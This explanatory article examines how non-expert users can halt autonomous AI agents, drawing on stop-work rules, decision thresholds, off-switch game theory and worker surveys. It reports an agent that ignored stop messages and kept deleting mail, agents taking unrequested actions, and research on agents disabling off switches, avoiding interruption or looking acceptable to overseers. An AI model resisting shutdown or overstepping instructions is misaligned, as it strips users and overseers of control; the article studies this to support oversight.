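# Giving non-expert users real authority to halt autonomous AI agents

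## What it means for a user to halt an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor. Halting an agent means making it stop acting while it is running, either temporarily or permanently. Many people who may need to do this are non-experts, who use or oversee an agent without the training to check the technical content of its work. They halt a single agent working on a task, whereas Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* discusses company-level kill switches for whole AI systems.

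Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only systems that met four criteria. Each system had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input and pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, using tools at least three times in a row on its own. It also had to handle vague instructions across different tasks and have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things there. A chatbot that only answers questions does not qualify because it lacks write access.

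### A mailbox and a pile of invoices

Suppose a florist with no technical training asks an agent to tidy the shop's mailbox and pay the invoices that are due. OpenAI advises against such open-ended prompts on its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, and gives "Check my email and handle everything" as an example.

The agent first turns the request into a plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that displays this plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite a step, ask for a new plan or accept the current one, and the agent starts work only after the user accepts. The florist's plan might be to find the invoices, check the due dates, pay through the bank's website and archive old messages. If the word "old" worries her, it is easiest to change now, before the agent has archived anything.

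Magentic-UI then works in a loop. In each round, a coordinating model briefly records whether the current step is complete, whether the task needs a new plan, and which helper program should do what next. The helper clicks, types or runs code and returns the result, and the next round begins. If the task needs a new plan, the user has to approve that one too.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, divide an agent into layers for perception, decision and execution. They stress that an agent can access only part of the state of the software it operates. A window may change, or a permission request may appear, after the agent has formed its plan. An agent that misreads a message can delete a file or transfer money, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake produces a wrong sentence.

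Before some actions, the agent shows an approval prompt asking the user's permission. Magentic-UI's developers sorted actions by whether they need approval. Uploading a file always does, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button might do anything, so a second model judges each case. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask before steps that are hard to undo or that create a financial commitment, and its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to check the recipient and the price before they confirm. The florist will therefore probably see a prompt for each payment. She may not see one when the agent moves messages, so she would have no chance to refuse beforehand.

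A florist is serving customers while an AI agent organizes her files. *Calm Agent* (2026) treats this situation as normal and proposes a design for users who are mainly busy with something else and check on the agent now and then. When the florist next checks, the folder of wedding orders is half empty, and she does not know why. The agent may have treated last spring's orders as clutter, or it may have filed them sensibly somewhere she has not looked. Real users have had similar surprises. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that Meta employees told the company its personal agent had taken actions they did not request.

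### Ways to step in

By this point the florist has had several ways to intervene, some of which are still available. They differ in what they stop and what they leave unchanged.

| Move | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the plan | Changes the steps before the agent starts | Mistakes that show up only during the work |
| Veto | Refuses one proposed action before the agent carries it out | The agent goes on with the rest of the task |
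| Pause | Halts the agent and keeps its state, so that the task can go on later | Messages already moved stay where they are |
| Take over | Gives the user the browser, to do some steps by hand | The agent needs to be told what changed before it resumes |
| Cancel | Halts the agent and ends the task | Half-finished work stays half finished |
| Rollback | Undoes what the agent did before the halt | It may restore messages but not recall a payment |
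| Escalation | Calls in someone with the power or knowledge to act | The agent keeps working until that person acts |

Pausing and cancelling are halts, and taking over begins with one. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses "intervention" only for temporary changes, after which the automated process resumes. Herrmann's example is a driver who stops an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past, then lets the car finish. He contrasts this with an emergency stop, which ends the process. A temporary halt suits a non-expert like the florist because she can pause first and find out afterwards whether she was right. Herrmann adds that users must be able to see clearly whether automatic operation has resumed. Otherwise, a user may believe that an agent is still paused when it has already resumed.

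Researchers can also measure what happens after someone steps in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps in which the human is in control. Its "handback rate" is how often the agent acts again afterwards. It counts as a handback if the florist drags the wedding orders back herself and lets the agent carry on with the invoices, but not if she pays the remaining invoices by hand.

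### Stop-work authority

Factories and oil platforms had to decide who may stop a job long before AI agents existed. Stop-work authority is a workplace rule that lets any worker stop a job they believe is unsafe. The United Steelworkers guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) describes it as a right to pause or halt a task, or even a major operation, until workers, union and management are all satisfied that the hazard is under control. This goes beyond the legal right to refuse dangerous work. As Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* explains, US law protects workers who refuse their own assignments but gives them less protection when they stop the work of others. Anyone who halts an agent is stopping work that is not their own, so stop-work authority is the relevant model.

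US federal regulation has included the authority to stop work in offshore oil and gas since 2013. The rule, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires operators to give all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when there is imminent risk or danger. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge must ensure that the work stops in an orderly and safe way. Work may resume only when one designated person on the facility determines that the danger is absent. The rule covers death, serious physical harm and significant environmental harm, so a missing folder of wedding orders would fall far below its threshold, but the same procedure can be applied to agents.

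The practice has older roots in manufacturing. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) goes back to 1896, when Sakichi Toyoda developed a power loom that stopped itself if a thread broke. A 1931 book describes an overhead cord that let any worker at Ford's River Rouge plant stop the conveyor. Toyota's first andon, a light that shows where a worker needs help, probably followed in the 1950s. Toyota UK's *Andon* explains in a reply to a reader that pulling a Toyota cord alerts a team leader, and the line stops only if the problem is not resolved in the time available.

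Having the cord did not guarantee that people would use it. Lean Blog cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, compared with about twice a week at a Ford truck plant in Dearborn. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes the blog, attributes the gap to what workers expected to happen after a pull. That is plausible, but the evidence is a press report on two plants, and a pull that first summons help is also easier to make than one that stops everybody's work.

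### Five conditions for real authority

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The paper calls a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give the person influence.

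Their analysis and the stop-work rules together suggest five conditions for a non-expert to have authority over an agent. The user must be able to tell that something is wrong, know that they may stop the agent, have a control within reach, and face no penalty for using it. The agent must then stop and stay stopped.

Users do not always need expertise to tell that something is wrong. An American organisation for older people reports that an early OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and anyone who buys eggs can see the problem. It is much harder to notice when an agent pays an invoice promptly and in the right amount, but to a fraudster's account. Sources differ on how much the user must understand. Sterz and colleagues consider it enough to know that there is a risk and which action would reduce it. Herrmann asks for more, arguing that a driver should know whether the parking system cannot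 recognise an obstacle at all or merely has a dirty camera. The florist can pause the agent with only the knowledge Sterz and colleagues require, but she needs something like the diagnosis Herrmann describes before she lets it continue.

Whether people know they may stop a task depends partly on training. OpenAI tells users to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious, but this advice is on a help page that the florist may never open. Offshore operators, by contrast, must train all new personnel in stop-work procedures and review those procedures at every safety meeting.

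Staufer and colleagues found a documented way for users to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied at the end of 2025. Four others acted autonomously with no documented stop option. The researchers used public information and did not test the agents, so these figures reflect what developers describe and don't establish whether the controls work.

A case from February 2026 shows that a control can exist and still be out of the user's reach. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had connected her mailbox to OpenClaw, an agent running on a computer in her home. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test mailbox, but her real one was so large that the software compacted its context, shortening its running record of the conversation, and lost the instruction.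 Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening she sent four messages from her phone, three of them orders to stop, while the agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. She had to run to the computer, where she terminated the agent, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

Yue is an expert who saw the error at once and knew what to do about it, but she had no working control at hand. A chat message is another input for the agent to process, whereas ending the program stops the agent regardless of how it handles its inputs.

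Workers who stop a job can be penalized for delaying it and annoying a manager. An agreement at the Delaware City refinery, which United Steelworkers reprint, rules out any loss of pay, seniority or benefits for a worker who stops a job, even if the hazard turns out not to be real. The florist has no manager, but she can still be penalized for a halt if the software discards an hour of good work along with the bad.

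Keeping an agent stopped requires a rule for who may restart its work and what they must check first. At NIST, the US standards institute, staff who stop an activity must prevent it from restarting inadvertently, and the line manager must evaluate the concern before work resumes. Preventing a restart can be harder with agents. Staufer and colleagues note that some business agents start by themselves whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Unless the halt also switches off that trigger, the next email could restart the agent.

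### Users, overseers and bystanders

The florist runs an agent for herself. She chose it and knows what she asked for, but her role can still change during a single session. Staufer and colleagues use a scale on which the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as the agent becomes more autonomous. A user can move through most of these roles in one chat window, and may not expect a request to set off actions in the outside world.

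An employee told to oversee an agent is in a weaker position. For example, a clerk at a chain of flower shops might watch an invoice agent that head office bought. The clerk may know better than anyone what a normal invoice looks like, but had no say in how the agent was set up and answers to a manager for delays. On some business platforms the only option is to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment, which is a drastic step for someone with doubts about one payment. The right to stop an agent could also be used to shift blame onto the employee. The United Steelworkers want agreements to forbid employers from blaming workers who failed to stop a job, and a safety manager warned in an interview with Safety+Health that authority to stop work can be "an inappropriate shift of responsibility".

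Bystanders are people affected by an agent that they neither run nor oversee, such as the couple whose wedding order has vanished. They have no stop button and may not know that an agent is involved. For 21 of the 30 products in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI. The couple can only escalate, by ringing the shop and hoping that whoever answers can halt the agent.

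### False stops and missed stops

A user can halt an agent when nothing is wrong, which is a false stop, or fail to halt it when something is wrong, which is a missed stop. The florist makes a false stop if she pauses the agent after it has filed the wedding orders correctly, and a missed stop if she goes back to her customers while it is deleting them. Herrmann connects both errors with trust. People who trust a system less than its reliability warrants spend effort on needless control, and those who trust it more than its reliability warrants let serious failures through.

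Users sometimes interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds, not because they suspect a fault. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies people who add to, revise or withdraw a request partway through a task. For example, a florist might pause an agent because she has remembered that her rent is due. Counting such pauses as suspected faults would overstate how often users think something has gone wrong.

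The florist could avoid missed stops by halting the agent at every surprise, but she would then make many false stops and get little work out of it. How readily she should halt it depends on how often it goes wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. With a good pause function, a false stop may delay her by only a few minutes, while a missed stop can lose her a season's orders if the agent permanently deletes them.

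## Theory: when a non-expert's stop does more good than harm

Three quantities determine how readily the florist should halt her agent. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, H the harm that a halt would prevent in that case, and C the cost of a false stop. If she lets the agent run, her expected loss is pH. If she halts it, she loses C only when nothing was wrong, so her expected loss is (1 − p)C. Halting is the better choice when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

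p > C / (C + H)

Suppose the agent may be about to pay a fraudulent $500 invoice, and a needless pause would cost the florist $5 worth of time. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 5/505, or about 1%. She should therefore pause the agent if she sees a 2% chance of fraud, even though nearly all such pauses will be needless. This low threshold helps a non-expert, who may have reason for doubt long before she can say what is wrong.

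Doctors use the same rule when a diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease treating and not treating have equal expected value. That probability varies widely with the treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. Similarly, a user can usually pause an agent without being very sure that something is wrong, but may need to be much surer before cancelling a long job and losing all the work.

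H covers only the harm that a halt can still prevent. If the agent has already sent $400 of the $500, H falls to $100 and the threshold rises to about 5%. The rule also assumes that somebody finds the fault before the work resumes. If the florist pauses the agent, misses the fault and lets it continue, she has spent the $5 and will still lose the $500.

### Rare faults and frequent false stops

When an agent rarely goes wrong, most stops will be false even if its users are fairly careful. Suppose shopkeepers like the florist run an agent 1,000 times, 10 of the runs are harmful, and they halt 40% of the harmful runs and 5% of the rest. (These rates are invented, though experimenters have measured how often non-experts notice errors.) The shopkeepers would make 4 correct stops and about 50 false ones, so only about 7% of their stops would be right.

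The 4 correct stops save $2,000 and the false ones cost only about $250, so the shopkeepers come out ahead even though most of their stops are false. If a false stop instead costs $50, perhaps because the agent has to start the job again, the same shopkeepers still save $2,000 but their false stops cost $2,475, so they would do better never to press the button.

Before a shopkeeper notices anything, a run has a 1% chance of being harmful. Shopkeepers are eight times as likely to halt a harmful run as a harmless one, so once one is suspicious enough to halt a run, the chance that it is harmful is about 7%. That is well above the 1% threshold for a $5 stop but below the 9% threshold for a $50 stop, so the $5 stop is worthwhile on average and the $50 stop is not. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* describes the same two steps for doctors, who revise the probability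 of disease after a test and then choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

| Harmful runs halted | Harmless runs halted | Cost of a false stop | Harm avoided | Cost of all false stops | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | $5 | $2,000 | about $250 | about +$1,750 |
| 40% | 5% | $50 | $2,000 | $2,475 | −$475 |
| 80% | 5% | $50 | $4,000 | $2,475 | +$1,525 |
| 40% | 2.5% | $50 | $2,000 | about $1,240 | about +$760 |

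Starting from the $50 case, doubling the share of harmful runs that shopkeepers catch improves the result by $2,000, while cutting the cost of a false stop to $5 improves it by over $2,200. The cost of a stop therefore matters as much as the user's skill. It is probably also easier to change, because a developer can build a pause that keeps the agent's work more easily than they can teach every shopkeeper to recognise a forged invoice. At $5 a stop, shopkeepers with no skill could halt every run for a check and roughly break even, provided the check found every fault.

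### The off-switch game

In the analysis so far, only the user has decided when to step in. But an agent that shows approval prompts also decides whether to act at once or give the user a chance to refuse. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to give a human that chance.

Their game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can carry out an action without asking, which may involve disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but does not know how much the action is worth to her.

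Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If she always judges correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

If she judges wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, she approves the good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 9(1 − e), and the bad one with probability e, which contributes −5e. Deferring is then worth 9 − 14e, which beats acting as long as e is below 5/14, or about 36%, so an agent with these beliefs should defer even to a user who is wrong a third of the time.

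Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version for a human who always decides in her own interest. Deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is best only if the human makes no mistakes. Their example of a human who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault or respond to it.

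A single error rate doesn't distinguish vetoing good actions from allowing bad ones, and the difference matters for non-experts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows a separate rate for each. If the user vetoes a share f of good actions and allows a share m of bad ones, deferring in the example is worth 9 − 9f − 5m. With the shopkeepers, who halt 5% of harmless runs and miss 60% of harmful ones, deferring is worth 5.55, so the agent should ask them. With a nervous user who vetoes 60% of good actions and misses only 5% of bad ones, it is worth 3.35, which is less than acting without asking. Deferring is better than acting without asking when 5(1 − m) is greater than 9f. This is the shopkeepers' calculation again, comparing the harm avoided with the loss from false stops.

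Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by assuming a "noisily rational" person, who approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes, but at any given β she is less likely to err when more is at stake. With β = 10, she would wrongly veto the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly approve the −50 action less than 1% of the time.

If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is:

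Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and Pr(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the human's corrections came at random. If approval does not rise with value on average, the robot gains nothing by deferring.

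The less certain an agent is about what its user wants, the stronger its incentive to defer. But designers can't add unlimited uncertainty, because an agent with no idea what its user wants cannot pick anything useful to propose.

### When an agent has reason not to ask

The original game assumes that there is only one decision, that the robot can ask the human without penalty, that both want the same outcome, and that the human knows everything the robot knows. Later researchers relaxed these assumptions and often found deference less secure.

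Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes Rob, an assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average, while deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. Because asking gains so little, Rob does better to book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. The limit was 36% in the earlier example, where the agent was about equally confident but a mistake would have done far more harm. Neth objects that the guarantee depends on the agent's prior beliefs about human preferences, which may be as hard to get right as the goals that the off-switch was meant to correct.

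Neth also distinguishes deferring to a user from learning from her. Rob might listen to Alice's answer and then book the hotel anyway, so an agent can value information from its user without giving her a veto.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a case for letting agents sometimes overrule error-prone users. It proves that a robot which infers what a fallible human wants from her orders, and acts on the best estimate, does at least as well as one that obeys every order. The proof requires a correct model of the human. When the robot's model left out something she cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should and could do worse than one that always obeyed. The paper therefore recommends erring on the side of obedience. That advice seems especially sound for a halt, since a needless pause usually does less harm than an agent that wrongly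 overrules its user.

Non-experts know less than the agent about the technical work, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show how this can weaken deference even when the human reasons perfectly. In their example, a user wants to delete files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely:

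| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user must decide knowing only which system she has. She refuses on the old system, where running the code earns −1 on average, and approves on the new one, where it earns +2. She and the agent together then earn 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code at worst fails harmlessly. Under the best policy, the agent therefore acts without asking half the time.

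If the agent could tell her exactly which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations. The pair would then earn 2, and the agent could always defer. Partial explanations are less reliable. Garber and colleagues constructed cases where giving the human more information, or letting the agent send one more kind of message, made the agent defer less often. For a non-expert, even a full technical report may be only a partial explanation, because she can use only the parts she understands.

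*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human who chooses under time pressure or cannot tell similar options apart. She chooses at random when two options are equally good, and reliably only when the difference between them is large compared with what she can discern. The paper also considers the burden of communicating. In the +10/−50 example, deferring to a user who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.6, which is 3.6 more than acting without asking, so asking does more harm than good if the burden of each prompt on her exceeds 3.6.

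*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to many steps. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it, and asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. In one simulation, the agent's original route crossed lava. The simulated human did not know the goal and could only pick at random among moves that avoided the lava, yet the two learned a route that reached the goal without any violations. This is encouraging for users who can recognise danger but don't know how to do the job, although the human was a program. In a second experiment, with realistic office and household tools, one language model played the human and another played the agent. The paper's framework does not let the human override the agent when it chooses not to ask, which is the case that most concerns a user with a stop button.

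An agent that regards its goal as settled has a stronger reason to avoid a veto. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that such an agent always counts a possible veto as a disadvantage, whatever its goal. A benevolent goal doesn't change this, since an agent can make people less likely to use their veto without harming anyone, for instance by becoming indispensable. *The shutdown problem* (2024) uses three theorems to show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways.

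These results describe idealised decision-makers. Neth points out that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, and Clark leaves open whether trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. The calculations can still help a developer decide when an agent should show an approval prompt, because the developer can estimate users' error rates and the harm at stake.

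### Safe interruptibility

An agent can also learn to avoid its stop button without reasoning about its user. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. If halts reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid situations in which people halt it.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and neglect the more important job, even though the worker only wanted to keep it dry.

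An agent can also learn to seek interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, explains why. If being switched off is worth zero, an agent has an incentive to prevent it when it expects positive reward from continuing, and to cause it when it expects negative reward. A safely interruptible agent does neither, because it learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

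Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, imposed from outside, instead of as part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of what comes next. They differ in the second part:

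- Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation. If a worker forces the robot to do something else, that estimate does not change.
- Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Forced actions lower the estimate, so the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to use an action the agent would have chosen itself when updating during an interruption.

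*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the effect of interruptions on an agent depends on the quantity its learning method optimises. Many readers had concluded that methods which learn from the agent's actual behaviour are unsafe and others are safe, but one version of Sarsa learns from the agent's own policy and still ignores interruptions. Methods that directly maximise the total reward actually received give an agent incentives to get round an overseer, either by moving to situations with less oversight, for example by disabling the switch, or by making its behaviour look acceptable to the overseer. However, an agent trained with a method that ignores interruptions also fails to notice and avoid damage to itself.

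The guarantee has limits for somebody who wants to stop an agent today. It holds only in the long run, after the agent has repeatedly explored every situation. To allow that exploration, Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the button to fail sometimes during learning, with the chance that it works rising towards certainty. They also assume that the designers gave the agent the right reward.

They left open whether policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, can be made safe in the same way. This is a serious gap, because developers train language-model agents with such methods, as Overman and Bayati did in their experiment. Scheduled stops are another open problem. An agent that will go offline at 2am should ideally finish or secure its work first, which it cannot do if it has learned to ignore interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement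 Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several learning agents that an operator can interrupt independently.

Safe interruptibility also covers only the kinds of halt the designers provide. It would not have helped Summer Yue, whose orders to stop reached her mailbox agent as ordinary chat messages.

### What the models leave out

The threshold rule assumes that one person bears both the harm from a bad action and the loss from a stop, but an employee bears them differently from her employer. Suppose a bad payment would cost a flower-shop chain $500 and a needless pause would cost it $5. The clerk who watches the agent might feel only a tenth of the $500 loss, but fear a reprimand for a needless pause as much as she would a $50 loss. The company would want her to halt the agent whenever the chance of a bad payment is above about 1%, but she will do so only when she thinks the chance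 is above 50%. Workers do name fear of consequences among their reasons for staying silent.

Feelings can move the threshold even without a manager. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* treats a doctor's decision as a combination of calculation and quick, intuitive judgement. In this model, a doctor who feels the harms of treatment strongly enough will demand more certainty before treating than the calculation requires. A user who dreads breaking something by pressing "stop" may likewise demand more certainty before pressing it.

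The off-switch game has only one human, so it leaves out social pressure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a second person as a possible extension. In a real office, a colleague may be waiting for the result, or a manager may have praised the agent that morning, and either can make halting the agent feel harder.

A user may develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them after many have proved harmless. The off-switch game omits this effect by giving her the same error rate on the hundredth prompt as on the first. A user who approves everything blocks no actions, good or bad, so in the +10/−50 example deferring to her is worth 9 − 5 = 4. The agent would achieve the same value without asking, and the prompts waste her time.

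Errors may also cluster where the agent is persuasive. Suppose a user vetoes only 1% of good actions but approves every bad one because the agent presents it convincingly. She is wrong about 11% of the time, far below the 36% limit, yet deferring to her is worth 3.91, slightly less than not asking at all. The noisily rational human cannot make this pattern of mistakes, since the worst actions are the easiest for her to reject. Real users can make it, and rewarding an agent during training for looking acceptable to an overseer would make it more likely.

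## Surveys: how often workers use the authority to stop work

The clerk at the flower-shop chain may hesitate to halt an agent because she is unsure what will happen to her afterwards. Workers with stop-work authority have faced the same choice for much longer. In two large surveys, they acted on well under half of the dangers they noticed, although most knew they were allowed to.

### How often workers step in

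In 2010, the RAD Group, a consulting firm that sells safety training, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, from manual workers on drilling rigs to chief operating officers. Two-thirds worked in oil and gas services. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011), by the firm's consultants, reports that 97% of respondents said company policy allowed them to stop work when they saw something unsafe, but that respondents intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

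In *Study*, an earlier article on the same survey, Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011) reported 1.2 interventions a week for every three unsafe acts seen, or 40%. The rate rose to 62% when employees also recorded the act under their company's observation programme. Recording an act may prompt people to speak up, but they may also prefer to record acts they have already dealt with. Many of these interventions were probably a few words to a colleague, so the rate of formal stops may have been lower.

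*Developing Performance Indicators for Alberta's Internal Responsibility System* (Barnetson, Foster and Matsunaga-Turnbull, 2018) reports on an online poll of 2,000 workers in the Canadian province of Alberta. A polling company ran it in spring 2017, using volunteers from its panel who broadly matched the province's workforce. Alberta law at the time required workers to refuse unsafe work, which the poll defined as work with a serious or immediate risk of harm. Of those polled, 79% knew they had the right to refuse such work, 7% thought they did not, and 15% were unsure.

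About 16% of the workers surveyed had encountered unsafe work in the previous year, and 49% of that group had refused it at least once. The 49% figure overstates how often workers refuse, because someone who turns down one dangerous job may accept the next. The researchers therefore checked how many of the 159 refusers had refused on the most recent occasion, and found that 109 had. Multiplying 49% by 109/159 gives about 34%, which they take as the true refusal rate.

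The two rates are similar but measure different things. RAD's 39% covers any unsafe act or condition that an employee noticed, including minor ones. The Alberta workers refused only about a third of the time even when they considered the danger serious.

### Why workers hold back

RAD asked employees for their usual reason for choosing not to intervene when they saw something unsafe. The most common answer, from 24.6%, was that the other person would become defensive or angry, and 19.8% said intervening would make no difference. The fear of a bad reaction had some basis, since employees reported that colleagues reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%.

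The consultants trace some of this friction to employees misjudging why others act unsafely. When asked about other people's unsafe acts, 82% of employees said others did not want to make the extra effort. Only 8% gave that as the usual reason for their own unsafe acts, while 58.7% said they usually did not realise they were acting unsafely. A worker who treats an honest mistake as laziness will probably get an angry reply.

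The consultants conclude from this that employees stay silent mainly because they lack the skill to intervene well. Their firm sells training in those skills, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The two leading reasons account for only about 44% of answers, so most employees gave some other reason. *Only When Employees Feel Supported Will They Step Up*, a 2018 trade article, nevertheless relies on the consultants' explanation when advising companies to teach their staff how to intervene.

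Alberta workers worried more about their employers. Among those who had faced unsafe work and not refused it, 32% did not want a reputation as a troublemaker, 18% did not want to cause their employer a problem, and 14% wanted to avoid punishment. Some expected nobody to take a refusal seriously, felt pressure to keep working, or did not know they could refuse, according to a conference talk on the poll (Foster, Barnetson and Matsunaga-Turnbull, 2018, *Research*).

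RAD's respondents did not name discouragement by supervisors as a main reason. This may be because RAD asked about correcting another person, while the Alberta researchers asked about turning down a task from an employer. The florist who runs her own agent has no boss to discourage her and no risk of offending the software. The clerk's situation is closer to that of the Alberta workers. She may also share the doubt that stopping makes any difference, particularly if an agent has ignored her before.

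### What happens after a stop

Employees in the RAD survey reported that the unsafe act did not stop after 20.7% of interventions, and that people later returned to it 52% of the time. Ragain and colleagues express the same results as success rates of 79% in the short term and 48% in the long term, so the 52% seems to include the acts that never stopped. On that reading, about 79 of every 100 interventions worked at once, but the unsafe behaviour came back in about 31 of those cases. The consultants estimate that employees immediately stop about a third of all the unsafe acts they see and permanently change about a fifth.

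The Alberta researchers asked refusers what happened next and let them choose more than one answer:

| Outcome of the refusal | Share of refusers |
|---|---|
| The worker took steps alone to make the work safer | 43% |
| The worker did the work even though it was unsafe | 34% |
| The supervisor got someone else to do it | 28% |
| The supervisor made the work safer | 24% |
| The work remained unsafe | 24% |
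| The employer punished the worker for refusing | 20% |
| The supervisor no longer asked the worker to do it | 14% |

Alberta law required the employer to investigate a refusal and remedy any imminent danger, but only 24% of refusers said a supervisor made the work safer, and 39% reported an outcome in which the work stayed unsafe. Six people said they were punished even though the employer had fixed the problem, which suggests that workers can be punished even when they are right to stop a job.

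Union members were more likely than other workers to see the work made safer (36% versus 15%). Among health-care workers, 56% said the work remained unsafe and 50% said they did it anyway, though Barnetson and colleagues urge caution because this group was small.

When a worker refuses a job and the supervisor gives it to someone else, the hazard remains and the second worker faces it. The same could happen with an agent if a second clerk can restart a job without knowing why the first clerk halted it.

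Contacting the government did not reliably solve the problem either. Among workers whose employer failed to make an unsafe workplace safe, about 72% fixed the problem themselves and only about 9% contacted the government. In a group of 61 people who did contact it, a third said no safety officer came. Another third said an officer came and ordered a remedy, often including a stop to work, and 30% said an officer came but took no action. Employers punished 11% of the group for calling.

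### Fear of retaliation

The Alberta researchers also asked all 2,000 workers whether certain actions would make their supervisor or employer treat them worse. Few workers expected worse treatment for small requests, but the share was much higher among those who routinely faced seven or more of 15 common workplace hazards.

| Action | All workers expecting harm | Workers facing seven or more hazards |
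|---|---|---|
| Asking for safety information | 10% | 43% |
| Reporting an injury | 10% | 40% |
| Refusing unsafe work | 18% | 47% |
| Complaining to a government safety officer | 23% | 54% |

Workers' fear of being punished for refusing seems realistic, since 18% of all workers expected bad treatment for it and 20% of those who had refused said they had been punished. Among workers who had refused before, 51% feared reprisal for doing it again, which may help explain why people who refuse once do not refuse every time.

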